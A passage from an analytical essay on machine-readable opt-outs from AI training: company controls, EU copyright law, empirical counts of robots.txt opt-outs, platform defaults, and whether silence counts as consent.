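Google applies the token to more than training, which makes it harder to interpret as evidence of what a publisher wants. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes Google's John Mueller as writing that Google plans to treat the token as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended. That switch controls both training and grounding, which means supplying pages to a model as it answers. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training and keep grounding. A publisher that dislikes training but wants Gemini to cite its articles therefore has to accept both or give up both. If it accepts both, anyone counting files will record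 it as welcoming training. Google's separate control over AI features in its search results doesn't help because, according to a Google help page, it has no effect on training.

Microsoft lets site operators control AI training and grounding separately. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, describes one setting for training, one for grounding, and a third that allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding services it offers to others. So an operator can keep an article out of training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite it.

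The change puts earlier objections at risk. Microsoft has treated NoArchive and NoCache, two older web page tags, as limits on AI use, but will stop on March 1, 2027. Sasson reports that once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every other page there. An operator who updates some pages but forgets the rest will therefore unintentionally withdraw the objection on the pages they missed. Microsoft will offer sites with the old tags a temporary grounding control from December 15, 2026 until September 2027.

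OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* is shorter and leaves more open. It promises that the company's existing crawler controls will continue to apply, but it doesn't explain what happens when a site's rule for GPTBot conflicts with the token, or whether the token will apply to pages that OpenAI gets from Common Crawl. For a forum that Common Crawl has already copied, whether the token applies to those pages may matter more than the starting date.

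Reports differ on whether Anthropic backs the draft. Sasson wrote that the company had announced nothing as of October 30, while Rijo counted it among four backers. They seem to differ because Anthropic's only statement was an email that afternoon, in which Kelley told the working group's mailing list that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft". This is a weaker commitment than Microsoft's, which has a date.

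Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, cautions that the proposal has no official standing. Anyone can submit a draft of this kind to the IETF, which receives over 1,000 a year. When she wrote on November 4, the working group had adopted the vocabulary and attachment drafts but had not yet considered this one. If the biggest AI companies all read the token, though, operators may use it whatever the working group decides. Cooper also thinks the companies missed an opportunity. Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the whole web search market, could have supported a matching token for search, so that operators could say "search yes, training no" in a few lines.

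The working group has since had trouble staying on technical subjects. On November 25, in response to a growing number of questions about competition law, Nottingham (2026) announced in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* that the chairs would treat sustained arguments of this kind as disruptive and moderate them. That keeps the group on schedule, but it leaves to some other forum the question of whether a dominant company may tie search traffic to AI use, which many publishers care about.

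### Who sends the signal

All these formats let a machine read the preference attached to a page, but they generally don't identify whose preference it is. Keller and Thomson write that, unless the source is explicitly identified, a developer should assume only that a preference in robots.txt came from a server. Whoever set it may have been expressing their own wishes, someone else's, or a mixture.

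Ana can't send an opt-out signal for her post because she would need to change the forum's robots.txt, its headers or a file at the root of the site. The platform controls the server, and the teacher may be able to change a few settings, but Ana can only post text. She can ask the teacher to opt the forum out, and the teacher may agree, perhaps after consulting members who would rather have their hull guides used to train models.

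Even then she may be too late, because under Illyes and Thomson's rules a crawler applies the robots.txt that is current when it fetches a page, and later changes don't affect copies it has already made. If a crawler copied Ana's post in April and the teacher opts out in June, the April robots.txt still applies to that copy until the crawler fetches the page again.

Her brother can do even less. Keller and Thomson allow for several parties stating preferences about the same material, so their model does not exclude him. But he has no server, and no format has a field for the people a page describes. If he knew the post existed, he could ask Ana to delete it, or write to each developer and rely on data protection law.

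### Copies on other sites

The news site that quoted Ana has its own robots.txt, which governs its copy of her sentences. The forum may refuse training while the publisher allows it. The publisher may also have sold a license, which Keller and Thomson expect to override a machine-readable objection unless the license's terms provide otherwise. They have a rule for conflicting signals, but a developer can apply it only after noticing that both pages contain the same three sentences.

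This problem is central to Ed Newton-Rex's case against opt-outs. Newton-Rex is a composer who resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work and later founded Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies models trained on licensed data. He objects that a website's opt-out covers only the copies on that website. A photographer can opt out her own site, but clients, fans and pirates will have posted her pictures on sites she doesn't control. More successful works are copied more, so their creators' opt-outs achieve less. He concludes that developers should ask permission before training on a work.

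Illyes and Thomson present their methods as complements to others, including two that would tie preferences to the work instead of the site. A preference embedded in a file, such as in a photo's metadata, stays with every copy that keeps the metadata. A registry would store preferences in a database next to something that identifies the work, so that a developer could look up the preference for any copy. Their draft doesn't define how to do either.

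This reply works better for photographs than for Ana's sentences. Illyes and Thomson concede that plain text has no standardized place for metadata, and a journalist who pastes three sentences into an article would leave any metadata behind. A registry could in principle recognize the sentences, but it would also need a way to identify the person who declared the preference. Ana, who wrote under a nickname to keep some privacy, would have to give some of it up to object. Newton-Rex's objection therefore still holds for text like forum posts. It is less clear that the objection shows developers must ask first, because a developer who asked the news publisher for permission would not have asked Ana either.

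### Bluesky's proposal for signals from each user

In March 2025 Bluesky proposed letting users send the signal themselves. In their account settings, they could say whether they wanted outsiders to use their public posts for generative AI, bulk datasets, web archives, or copying to other social networks, and they could leave any of these unset. The settings would be public and machine-readable. Bluesky compared their force to that of robots.txt, since it expected good actors to respect them but could not compel anyone to.

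The proposal fixes the main defect of a server's signal. If Ana posted on Bluesky and set generative AI to "no", a developer would know that the person who controls her account, not a hosting company, had made the choice. The proposal would also make copies less of a problem. Each post belongs to an account with a permanent identifier, so a developer who finds the post in someone else's dataset can look up the author's current preference.

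But this works only if the dataset keeps the identifiers, because without them nobody can check an author's settings, and publishing them was one of Daniel van Strien's mistakes. A dataset builder could instead check every setting first, delete the posts of those who refuse, and then remove the identifiers, but the posts of anyone who refused later would stay in the dataset.

User settings also do nothing for data subjects. If Ana allows training on everything she writes, that includes what she wrote about her brother's diagnosis. An account-wide setting is too coarse even for Ana, who might want to allow training on her varnish advice but not on her post about the hospital.

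### Legal force in the European Union

In most places, a developer who ignores an opt-out signal breaks a custom, or perhaps a contract, but in the EU the developer may infringe copyright. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive permits text and data mining unless rightsholders have "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for content online (Article 4(3)). A separate article covers research organizations that mine for scientific purposes, and reservations do not affect them.

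Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting these reservations with state-of-the-art technology. The duty applies to providers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it.

Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Under Measure 1.3, signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They also commit to respecting other machine-readable protocols if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed on after discussions at EU level. According to Cooper, most of the largest American and European model developers have signed. Google has described the October token as consistent with the Code.

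The Code does not fully settle which protocols qualify. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on the question, aiming to publish a list of accepted protocols and revise it from time to time. Being listed would matter a great deal to the TDM Reservation Protocol, which lacks the backing that robots.txt has from the large AI companies. But it would not change who can send a signal. The directive lets rightsholders opt out, but only whoever runs the server can edit its robots.txt file. Ana holds the copyright in her post but can't edit the file. The teacher may be able to edit the file but doesn't hold the copyright, and Ana's brother has neither the copyright nor access to the file.

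A German case shows why this division can matter. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a Hamburg nonprofit that had built a free dataset of nearly six billion links to captioned images. LAION had downloaded the images to check that the captions matched them. One was a photo of Kneschke's, which it downloaded from a photo agency's website in 2021. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading. Kneschke relied on those terms, which the agency had written in ordinary English for its whole catalog.

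Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024 because it had collected the images for research. The court remarked in passing that a reservation written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since AI systems can now understand such text. In December 2025 the higher regional court also ruled for LAION. It accepted the general mining exception as a further ground because Kneschke had not shown that the technology of 2021 could automatically read the agency's sentence as a reservation. The court allowed a further appeal, which was last reported as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

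The higher court judged machine-readability by the technology of 2021, which left open whether the same sentence would count today, when any chatbot can understand it. If it would, Ana could reserve her rights by ending her post with "please don't train AI on this". She could object herself, without relying on anyone's server, and the objection would stay with any copy of the whole post (though not with three sentences quoted in a newspaper). But no standards body has adopted a sentence in a post as a protocol, so companies could ignore it and still keep their promise under Measure 1.3, unless the court in Karlsruhe or the Commission decides otherwise.

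## What counts of opt-out signals reveal

Anyone can download a site's robots.txt file, so researchers can count how many sites object to AI training. Their results range from under 1% to nearly 80% of sites, depending on which sites they checked and what they counted as an objection. Lawenda has gone furthest in finding out who set each signal.

### Five national webs

In October 2026, Lawenda visited every domain that Common Crawl had recorded under the national endings of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. About 3.4 million sites responded. He counted a site as opting out if its robots.txt blocked a known AI crawler from the whole site or carried a Content Signal against training. He also counted opt-outs made through the TDM Reservation Protocol, "noai" tags in the page, or objections in ordinary language in a few files meant for machines. He did not count rules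 that block all crawlers, because they aren't specific to AI.

In total, 45,837 sites, or 1.33%, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs relied mainly on crawler names or Content Signals in robots.txt. The TDM Reservation Protocol was the main signal for at most 1.73% of opt-outs.

A shop platform, hosting company or content management system writes the robots.txt file for most site owners, so the same file appears on thousands of sites. Lawenda collected the templates of vendors that write opt-outs and compared the opt-out files with them. Lawenda also used help pages and archived copies to determine whether each vendor opts its customers out automatically.

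| Who set the opt-out | How Lawenda recognized it | Share of opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor, by default | The file matches the template of a platform or host that opts sites out unless the owner changes the setting | 78% in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia, 15% to 20% elsewhere |
| An owner, using a vendor's switch | The file matches a template that appears only after the owner turns it on | 13% in Poland, at most 3% elsewhere |
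| Someone whose file spread | The file matches no template but is identical on at least two sites | The remainder |
| Someone working on one site | Every other file | 42% in Poland, 51% in Hungary, 58% in Germany, 22% in Slovakia |

Many of the files in the bottom row do not seem to have been written individually for their sites. Lawenda used a language model to label them, and it classified 43% as generated by a tool. When he ignored trivial differences between files, such as blank lines and the site's own address, only 0.23% to 0.44% of reachable sites still had a unique opt-out file.

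The method seems to classify what it finds correctly. The language model, which had not seen Lawenda's results, agreed with him on whether a site opted out for 299 of the 300 sites in a test sample. The check for opt-outs he had missed was much less precise, and he could have missed up to about a quarter of them.

Opt-out rates depend heavily on the default setting. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, blocks AI crawlers by default, and 95.2% of its 2,558 Polish shops have the block. On Shoptet, another shop platform that opts its customers out, the figure is between 60% and 67% in the three countries where it has many shops. Squarespace's AI opt-out setting is off by default, and 0.19% of its live sites in the study had turned it on. Cloudflare's customers also have to turn on its managed robots.txt file, according to Cloudflare's *Managed robots.txt*, and between 0.32% and 2.09% had done so.

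Nearly all of the gap must come from the setting, because it is hard to believe that 95% of one group of customers objects to training and 0.2% of the other does. Some of the gap could reflect what customers want, since a Polish shopkeeper and a German photographer with a Squarespace portfolio may not agree about AI.

### How one platform produced most Czech opt-outs

Shoptet writes the robots.txt file for the shops it hosts. In late summer 2026, many of these files gained a Content Signal line that allows search but not AI training.

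Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops' files. In 23 of them, the line first appeared between the August and September copies, which suggests that the platform added it in a single release. Shoptet's help pages describe separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training. The defaults allow search, leave AI answers unspecified and disallow training, which produces exactly this line. A trial shop opened in November had the same values preselected.

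This template accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, assuming the shops would not have opted out some other way. So the Czech rate probably more than quadrupled in about a month, though there is no sign that Czech shopkeepers had changed their minds about AI.

Owners can change the setting. About 1% of Shoptet shops have a line that permits every use, and their owners almost certainly chose it, since Shoptet doesn't preselect it. The other shops without the opt-out have no Content Signal. It is unclear from their files whether the owners cleared the setting or the platform never filled it in.

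In the national totals, Czech sites opt out of AI training more than five times as often as German sites, but this doesn't show that Czechs object to it that much more often. When Lawenda accounted for each site's platform, the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33, and the gap between Slovakia and Germany from 2.36 to 0.38. He left out the German host PixelX because he could recognize its sites only by their opt-out. Poland's gap with Germany barely changed, because individual files and Cloudflare's switch account for more of its opt-outs.

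Lawenda identifies a shop's platform from the same file that holds the opt-out, using different lines. A shop that has replaced its platform's file therefore appears to have no platform, which probably makes the platforms' influence seem larger than it is. But the drop is so steep that this is unlikely to change the conclusion for the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

A platform that writes no opt-out leaves all its customers' sites open to training, which is also a choice the customers didn't make. Lawenda notes that cookie banners often default to collecting data, whereas Shoptet's and IdoSell's defaults favor the rightholder. Shoptet may be protecting many people who would object to training if they thought about it, but it is also making a decision for them that some might reverse, for instance because they want AI models to know their products.

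He describes three ways a platform could handle the choice. It could opt everyone out and tell them how to change this, which would cover the most sites. It could ask each new customer, as Cloudflare has done for new domains since July 2025, which would give the best evidence that someone made a decision. Or it could set nothing and leave the choice to owners, most of whom will never change the setting.

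The law is unsettled on whether a vendor's default counts as the rightholder's own reservation. In the LAION case, Hamburg's higher regional court attributed a photo agency's reservation to the photographer, whose licensee the agency was under a contract. A shopkeeper also has a contract with Shoptet, but as a customer, and may never have discussed AI with the company. If courts decide that defaults don't count, most Czech opt-outs on Lawenda's list will lose their legal force.

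### The sites that Common Crawl doesn't list

Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so sites that opt out by blocking its crawler, CCBot, rarely appear in a list of domains taken from its data. Anyone who counts opt-outs from such a list will miss most of them.

Lawenda could measure this error in Slovakia because the Slovak registry publishes all 493,505 registered .sk domains. He drew 10,000 at random, of which 7,787 were reachable. Common Crawl had listed only about a quarter of those.

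| Reachable sites in the Slovak sample | On Common Crawl's list (2,010) | Not on the list (5,777) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out in any way | 2.94% | 4.78% |
| Opt out and name CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% |
| Opt out without naming CCBot | 2.59% | 2.03% |

The whole difference comes from sites that block CCBot. Opt-outs that don't block CCBot are about as common on the list as off it, and the small difference could easily be chance. Across the full sample, 4.30% of sites opt out, with a margin of error from 3.87% to 4.78%, so the list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs. Lawenda acknowledges that the direction of this result is close to true by definition, though we couldn't have guessed its size.

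The random sample also weakens the claim that platforms set most opt-outs. Vendor defaults set 71% of opt-outs on the Slovak list but 30% in the random sample, and individual files set 22% on the list but 47% in the sample. Shoptet's line doesn't block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list, while sites that block crawlers by name tend to drop off it. Cloudflare's managed file does block CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that use it were missing from the list.

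So among the sites Common Crawl covers, three quarters of opt-outs come from one platform, but that isn't true of the Slovak web as a whole. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason. Lawenda can't correct it because the other four registries don't publish their lists.

How much the flaw matters depends on what the list is used for. A developer that trains only on Common Crawl never receives the missing sites, so in its case these opt-outs have already worked. But a regulator who used the list to count the Slovak sites that object, or the objections that come from their owners, would get a badly wrong answer.

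### Why other counts are higher

In *Consent in Crisis*, the first large study of the subject, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 domains whose text appears in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open collections of training text derived from Common Crawl. They used archived copies of the sites to track their rules from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, sites that fully blocked at least one AI developer or web archive held about 1% of the text in these collections. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that site operators could block GPTBot, and by April 2024 the share had risen to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% within a year, and among news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%.

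These shares measure text, so a newspaper with a million articles counts for far more than a village choir's homepage. When Longpre and colleagues counted sites instead, they found restrictive robots.txt files on 26.5% of the 2,000 largest sources and on 3.4% of a random sample, which is within the range Lawenda later found for whole countries. The CCBot problem probably affects their audit less, even though its sources came from Common Crawl, because the three collections end in June 2023 at the latest, before most of the blocking began. A site that started blocking that autumn was already on the list.

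Longpre and colleagues also found that about 45% of the text in C4 comes from sites whose terms of use restrict crawling or AI use. Lawenda searched such terms specifically for refusals of data mining or AI training, and estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of sites have one. The two results are compatible because large sites with lawyers hold much of the text, and many of them ban crawling without mentioning AI.

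Newer studies mostly count sites, and their samples differ. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of startups that sell software and financial services. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million sites that Chrome users visit most. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the top 10,000 sites on Tranco, a popularity ranking made for researchers. Other studies focus on news. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the media, keeps a running count of about 500 publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares reputable news sites with sites that spread misinformation. Search Engine Journal reported that the company BuzzStream had done a count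 of 100 leading news sites in the US and UK.

| Source | Sites | What counted as an objection | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda | Sites on Common Crawl's lists for five countries | Any of several signals against AI training | 0.70% to 3.82% |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 startups | Blocking at least one training crawler | 3.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | The top million sites | Blocking GPTBot | 10.6% |
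| AnswerIndex | Those of the top 10,000 with a readable robots.txt | Blocking GPTBot | 16.8% |
| IPTC | 504 news publishers | Blocking GPTBot | 38.1% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable news sites with a robots.txt | Blocking at least one of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% |
| Search Engine Journal | 100 leading news sites | Blocking at least one training crawler | 79% |

Popularity explains much of the variation in opt-out rates. In each of Lawenda's five countries, sites on the Tranco list opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites, and the gap remains after adjusting for platform and country. Of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000, 31.3% opt out, compared with 0.70% of German sites overall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern, with 25.2% of the top thousand sites blocking GPTBot.

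The kind of site matters as much. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of news outlets block GPTBot, but only 4% of shopping sites do. Startups mostly want publicity, and 82.1% of those in the sample by Mehri and colleagues don't name any AI crawler. (Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, though they fixed their method before collecting the data.) Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023.

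The share of news publishers that block AI crawlers also varies by country. *How many news websites block AI crawlers* (Fletcher, 2024), a Reuters Institute factsheet, reports that at the end of 2023, 79% of the most widely used news sites in the US were blocking OpenAI, compared with 20% in both Poland and Mexico. Figures based on American and British outlets are therefore a poor guide to news sites in the rest of the world.

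The count also depends on how opting out is defined. Among the IPTC's publishers, 38.1% block GPTBot, but 49.1% block at least one of the crawlers on its list, so a researcher could truthfully report either number as the opt-out rate for the same sites.

AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% of top sites blocked GPTBot, then corrected the figure to 16.8% four days later without visiting any new sites. It had counted 715 sites that refused access to their robots.txt file as blocking every crawler. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that meets such a refusal may assume no restrictions. The corrected figure follows the standard, but it is a strange measure of what operators want, since some of those 715 sites may have set up their servers to keep all robots out.

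Counts that look for named AI crawlers can also miss the strictest sites. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and allow only those they approve. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the Journal has moved to disallowing all bots by default. A file that blocks every robot with a few exceptions may contain no rule naming GPTBot, so it would not count as an opt-out under Lawenda's definition. When he added files that block all crawlers, his range rose to between 1.19% and 4.03%. It is unclear whether he should have included them, because many sites blocked all robots for reasons unrelated to AI.

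A site can also refuse crawlers at the server, which leaves nothing in its robots.txt. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. They inferred that 1,433 sites were turning those crawlers away. Only 35 of these sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt. So for popular sites, a count based on robots.txt could miss about as many objecting sites as it finds.

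This gap may be growing. Chowdhury (2026) describes in *terms.txt* how Cloudflare planned to start blocking training crawlers on September 15, 2026, on any page with advertising, for every new domain whose owner doesn't opt out. That is delegated consent on a far larger scale than Shoptet's, and Lawenda's method can't detect it.

### What artists know about robots.txt

Few small sites opt out, which could mean that few of their operators mind. Liu and colleagues tested this for one group with a lot at stake, surveying 203 artists who share their work online. About two thirds described themselves as professionals.

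Over 97% of the artists surveyed said they would like a way to block AI crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, 75% of that group said they were likely or very likely to use it. Of the 38 artists who knew about robots.txt and had a personal website, 27 had never used it, most often because they didn't know how, and nine had no control over the file.

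Liu and colleagues then looked at 1,182 artists' websites listed by two professional associations. More than three quarters were on one of eight hosting services. Of these, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt freely, and none of the artists using it had done so. The researchers bought an account and found the interface confusing. Carbonmade blocked AI crawlers for all its customers. Squarespace offered a single button for opting out, and 17% of its artists had pressed it.

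That 17% is far below the 75% of artists who said they would use robots.txt after hearing about it, which suggests that many people who object never opt out, even when opting out is easy. But it is also about ninety times the 0.19% that Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in general. The ratio is rough because the samples differ in date and country, but artists clearly use the same button much more than other people do. Whether someone switches on an opt-out is therefore evidence of what they want.

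The survey's sample favors its conclusion. The researchers recruited artists through professional networks and asked them to pass the questionnaire on, and artists who don't worry about AI had less reason to take part. Most respondents had already acted against AI, and 71% of those used Glaze, a tool that alters images to protect them from AI models and that one of the paper's authors helped create. The finding about knowledge is more reliable than the one about attitudes, because people this concerned should, if anything, know more about robots.txt than other artists do.

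Many of the artists also doubted that AI companies would respect the file. Liu and colleagues set up two test sites and monitored them for six months. Seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited unprompted, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl, obeyed the file. ByteDance's crawler read the rules but ignored them. So at least some of the artists were giving up on a tool that would mostly have worked.

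### From a site's declaration to a person's preference

A careful count shows what sites declare to crawlers. A large newspaper's rule is decent evidence of what the publisher wants, because somebody there probably chose it, but it may be a bargaining position. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* quotes Harry Clarkson-Bennett of the Telegraph, who gave "almost no value exchange" as his reason for blocking. He would apparently prefer no training to unpaid training, but his rule doesn't show whether he would accept paid training. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their blocks on GPTBot, and many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI.

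Stack Exchange was one of the companies with a deal. Volunteers write the questions and answers on its sites, including Stack Overflow. When those sites stopped blocking GPTBot, a count would have recorded a change from objecting to not objecting. But the company made the deal, and the volunteers might not have changed their minds. If the platform that hosts Ana's forum signed a similar agreement, the count would also stop recording an objection for her post about her brother.

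Counting sites also gives a small shop the same weight as a forum with a million members. Most Czech opt-outs on Lawenda's list cover product pages, where little privacy is at stake. A national opt-out rate could rise or fall sharply while the number of personal posts covered stayed the same.

Some opt-out signals also fail to reflect what site operators intended. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites disallowed crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognize while allowing its real crawler. These operators evidently wanted to keep Anthropic out, but the rules had no effect. Of the sites that blocked any AI company or archive in the study, 91.5% blocked OpenAI and only 52.2% blocked Meta. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many operators don't know all the crawler names, which seems more likely than a widespread preference for Meta.

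The absence of a signal is harder still to interpret. Longpre and colleagues explicitly declined to say that a site without restrictions had consented. Lawenda is just as cautious, noting that his data do not measure small site owners' preferences or resources. An owner may not know about the setting, may not care, or may want to show up in AI search results.

Lawenda also notes that his figures cover a single month and that his lists probably understate how many sites opt out. He recognizes only the templates he knows about, so he can mistake a vendor's file with small local edits for the owner's own work. He makes no claim about which signals are legally valid or which ones crawlers obey.

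He most wants research on how well a site's setting reflects its owner's preferences. He proposes asking people whose sites run on hosted platforms whether they know about the setting that opts them out. This would help explain the Czech numbers by showing how many Shoptet shopkeepers agree with a choice they may never have noticed. The survey would not cover people who write on other people's sites, or the people they write about.

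## Whether silence counts as agreement

Ana can't edit her forum's robots.txt file, but if she had posted publicly on X or Facebook, she might have had her own setting for refusing AI training. Several large platforms train models on users' posts unless a user refuses, and they treat anyone who leaves the setting alone as having no objection.

### Settings on individual accounts

Duffy's 2024 CNN article, *Social media platforms are using what you create for artificial intelligence*, covers the options on the main networks. The last row of the table comes from a German court judgment of May 2025.

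| Platform | Default for public posts | How a user could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| X | Training on | Untick a box under Settings, Privacy and Safety, Data Sharing and Personalization, Grok; or make the account private |
| LinkedIn | Training on, except in Europe | Switch off "Data for Generative AI Improvement" under Settings & Privacy, Data Privacy |
| Reddit | Training on, including by companies that license the posts | No way to refuse |
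| Meta, outside Europe | Training on | Make the account private |
| Meta, in the EU from May 2025 | Training on, for adults | Fill in an objection form, or stop sharing posts publicly |

LinkedIn has since dropped its exception for Europe. In November 2025 it began training on members' data there too, again with the setting on.

The platforms treat past posts differently. LinkedIn warned that switching the setting off would stop future training but not affect training already done. In Europe, Meta claimed the right to train on everything adults had shared publicly since opening their accounts, but a user who objected before training began could keep all of it out of the training data. Meta has also said it may use information about people without accounts, such as a photo a friend posted.

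None of these companies appears to have published how many users refuse. The closest figures are for website owners, such as the 0.19% of sites on Squarespace that had turned on its AI opt-out.

### Simmons's conditions

Political philosophers have argued for centuries about whether silence counts as consent, because few citizens ever expressly agree to be governed. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by owning land in its territory or even by traveling on its roads. A. John Simmons objected in the 1970s that on this view people could consent without knowing it, which he thought absurd.

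Simmons did not think that silence never counts. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented, and their silence binds them as fully as a vote would. It does so because the situation meets five conditions:

1. It is clear that the chairman is asking for consent, and the members know it.
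2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do so.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for them.

If members could object only by turning a perfect back handspring, or by resigning and losing their benefits, their silence would show nothing.

Simmons requires the person to be aware of the request, and X's setting fails this condition. X did not tell users it had begun training on their posts, and they found out because some of them noticed a change in its policy. Meta did much better in Europe, where it announced its plans on April 14, 2025 and followed up with emails and in-app notifications. But sending a notice doesn't guarantee that people are aware of it. In a poll commissioned by the privacy group noyb (2025), only about 40% of German users remembered Meta's notices,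 though more had heard of the plan in some other way.

Meta's users had about six weeks to object before training began on May 27, which seems reasonable, and the date was public. LinkedIn's users got an opt-out setting only after the company had trained models on their posts, so they couldn't object beforehand. Open-ended settings also have no deadline, like the end of the board meeting, after which silence counts as a decision. If a user plans to think about it next month, their posts are used for training in the meantime.

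Filling in one form is easy, but most people have accounts on several platforms, each with its own form or menu. Ana's real post is on a forum that any developer can crawl, so she would first have to find out which developers had copied it.

Meta's European users could object through a form without losing anything, so they were free to refuse in Simmons's sense. A photographer outside Europe who finds clients through a public Instagram account was not free in that sense if the only way to refuse was to make the account private. Reddit's users could refuse only by leaving or by posting in private communities, so refusing meant giving up their part in the site's public discussions.

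Meta's European opt-out could produce real consent from users who read the notice, understood it, thought about it and did nothing because they didn't mind. Some users surely fit that description, but their accounts look exactly like those of people who deleted the email unread.

Not everyone accepts conditions as strict as Simmons's. Joseph Raz thought that a person can consent without intending to take on an obligation. His example, according to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, is someone who only wants to enjoy a park but enters after seeing a notice that all visitors must follow certain rules. Raz still required the person to believe that her behavior would change what others may do, so someone who never saw the notice has not consented on his view either. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active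 dissent. By that definition, nearly every platform user has consented. But Cíbik proposes it for judging whether a government is legitimate, and citizens have long been able to dissent through elections and protests, whereas most people had never heard of AI training when they opened their accounts.

### What defaults do

In the best-known study of default effects, *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where residents are not donors unless they sign up, and 42% chose to be donors. A second group imagined a state where everyone is a donor unless they refuse, and 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% chose to donate.

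Johnson and Goldstein compared organ donation in European countries. In four countries where people had to sign up, between 4% and 28% were donors. In seven countries that presumed consent, the figure was between 86% and almost 100%. Germany had 12% and neighboring Austria 99.98%. They suggested that people may take a default as a recommendation, that changing it takes effort, and that people are reluctant to give up what they already have.

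The country figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a country that presumes consent counts everyone who hasn't refused. Austria's 99.98% therefore shows agreement only if silence counts as agreement. Later studies also cast doubt on whether presumed consent leads to more transplants. *Comparison of organ donation and transplantation rates between opt-out and opt-in systems* (Arshad, Anderson and Sharif, 2019) compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in the number of deceased donors. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker and colleagues, 2024) found no rise in donation rates in five countries that switched to presumed consent. One likely reason is that doctors in many of these countries still ask the family instead of relying on silence.

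This criticism does not undermine the online experiment, and for AI training its most useful part is the group given no default. Presuming consent gave nearly the same result as asking people, because most of them favored donation. But we know this only because Johnson and Goldstein did ask. If most people had opposed donation, presuming consent would probably still have kept many of them on the donor list.

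### How much a silent user reveals

Suppose a platform with 100,000 users trains on their posts by default, and 90% of the users object. Few objectors come across the setting that turns training off, so only 2% of them use it. Of the users who don't object, 0.1% turn training off for some unrelated reason.

| | Users who object | Users who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Switch training off | 1,800 | 10 |
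| Leave the setting alone | 88,200 | 9,990 |

Of the 98,190 silent users, 88,200 object, which is 89.8%. Among all users the figure is 90%, so a user's silence is almost no evidence of whether they object. The platform could still truthfully announce that 98% of its users had left training on. Using the switch is excellent evidence of objection, since 1,800 of the 1,810 people who did so object.

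The numbers are invented, but the result depends mostly on how few people use the switch. If 30% of users objected, 29.6% of the silent ones would. In the original example, if 17% of objectors used the switch, which is the share of artists on Squarespace who pressed its opt-out button, there would still be an 88% chance that a silent user objected. If four in five objectors used it, the chance would be 64%. A silent user would be more likely to agree than to object only if more than about 89% of objectors used the switch.

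A default refusal, like the one in the forum software that opts every operator out, is equally weak evidence of what people want. Suppose 90% of a platform's users object to training, and 2% of the willing users switch it on, along with 0.1% of the objectors, by mistake. Of the users still opted out, 90.2% would object, almost the same share as before. If only 10% of users had objected, about nine in ten of the remaining refusals would belong to people who were willing.

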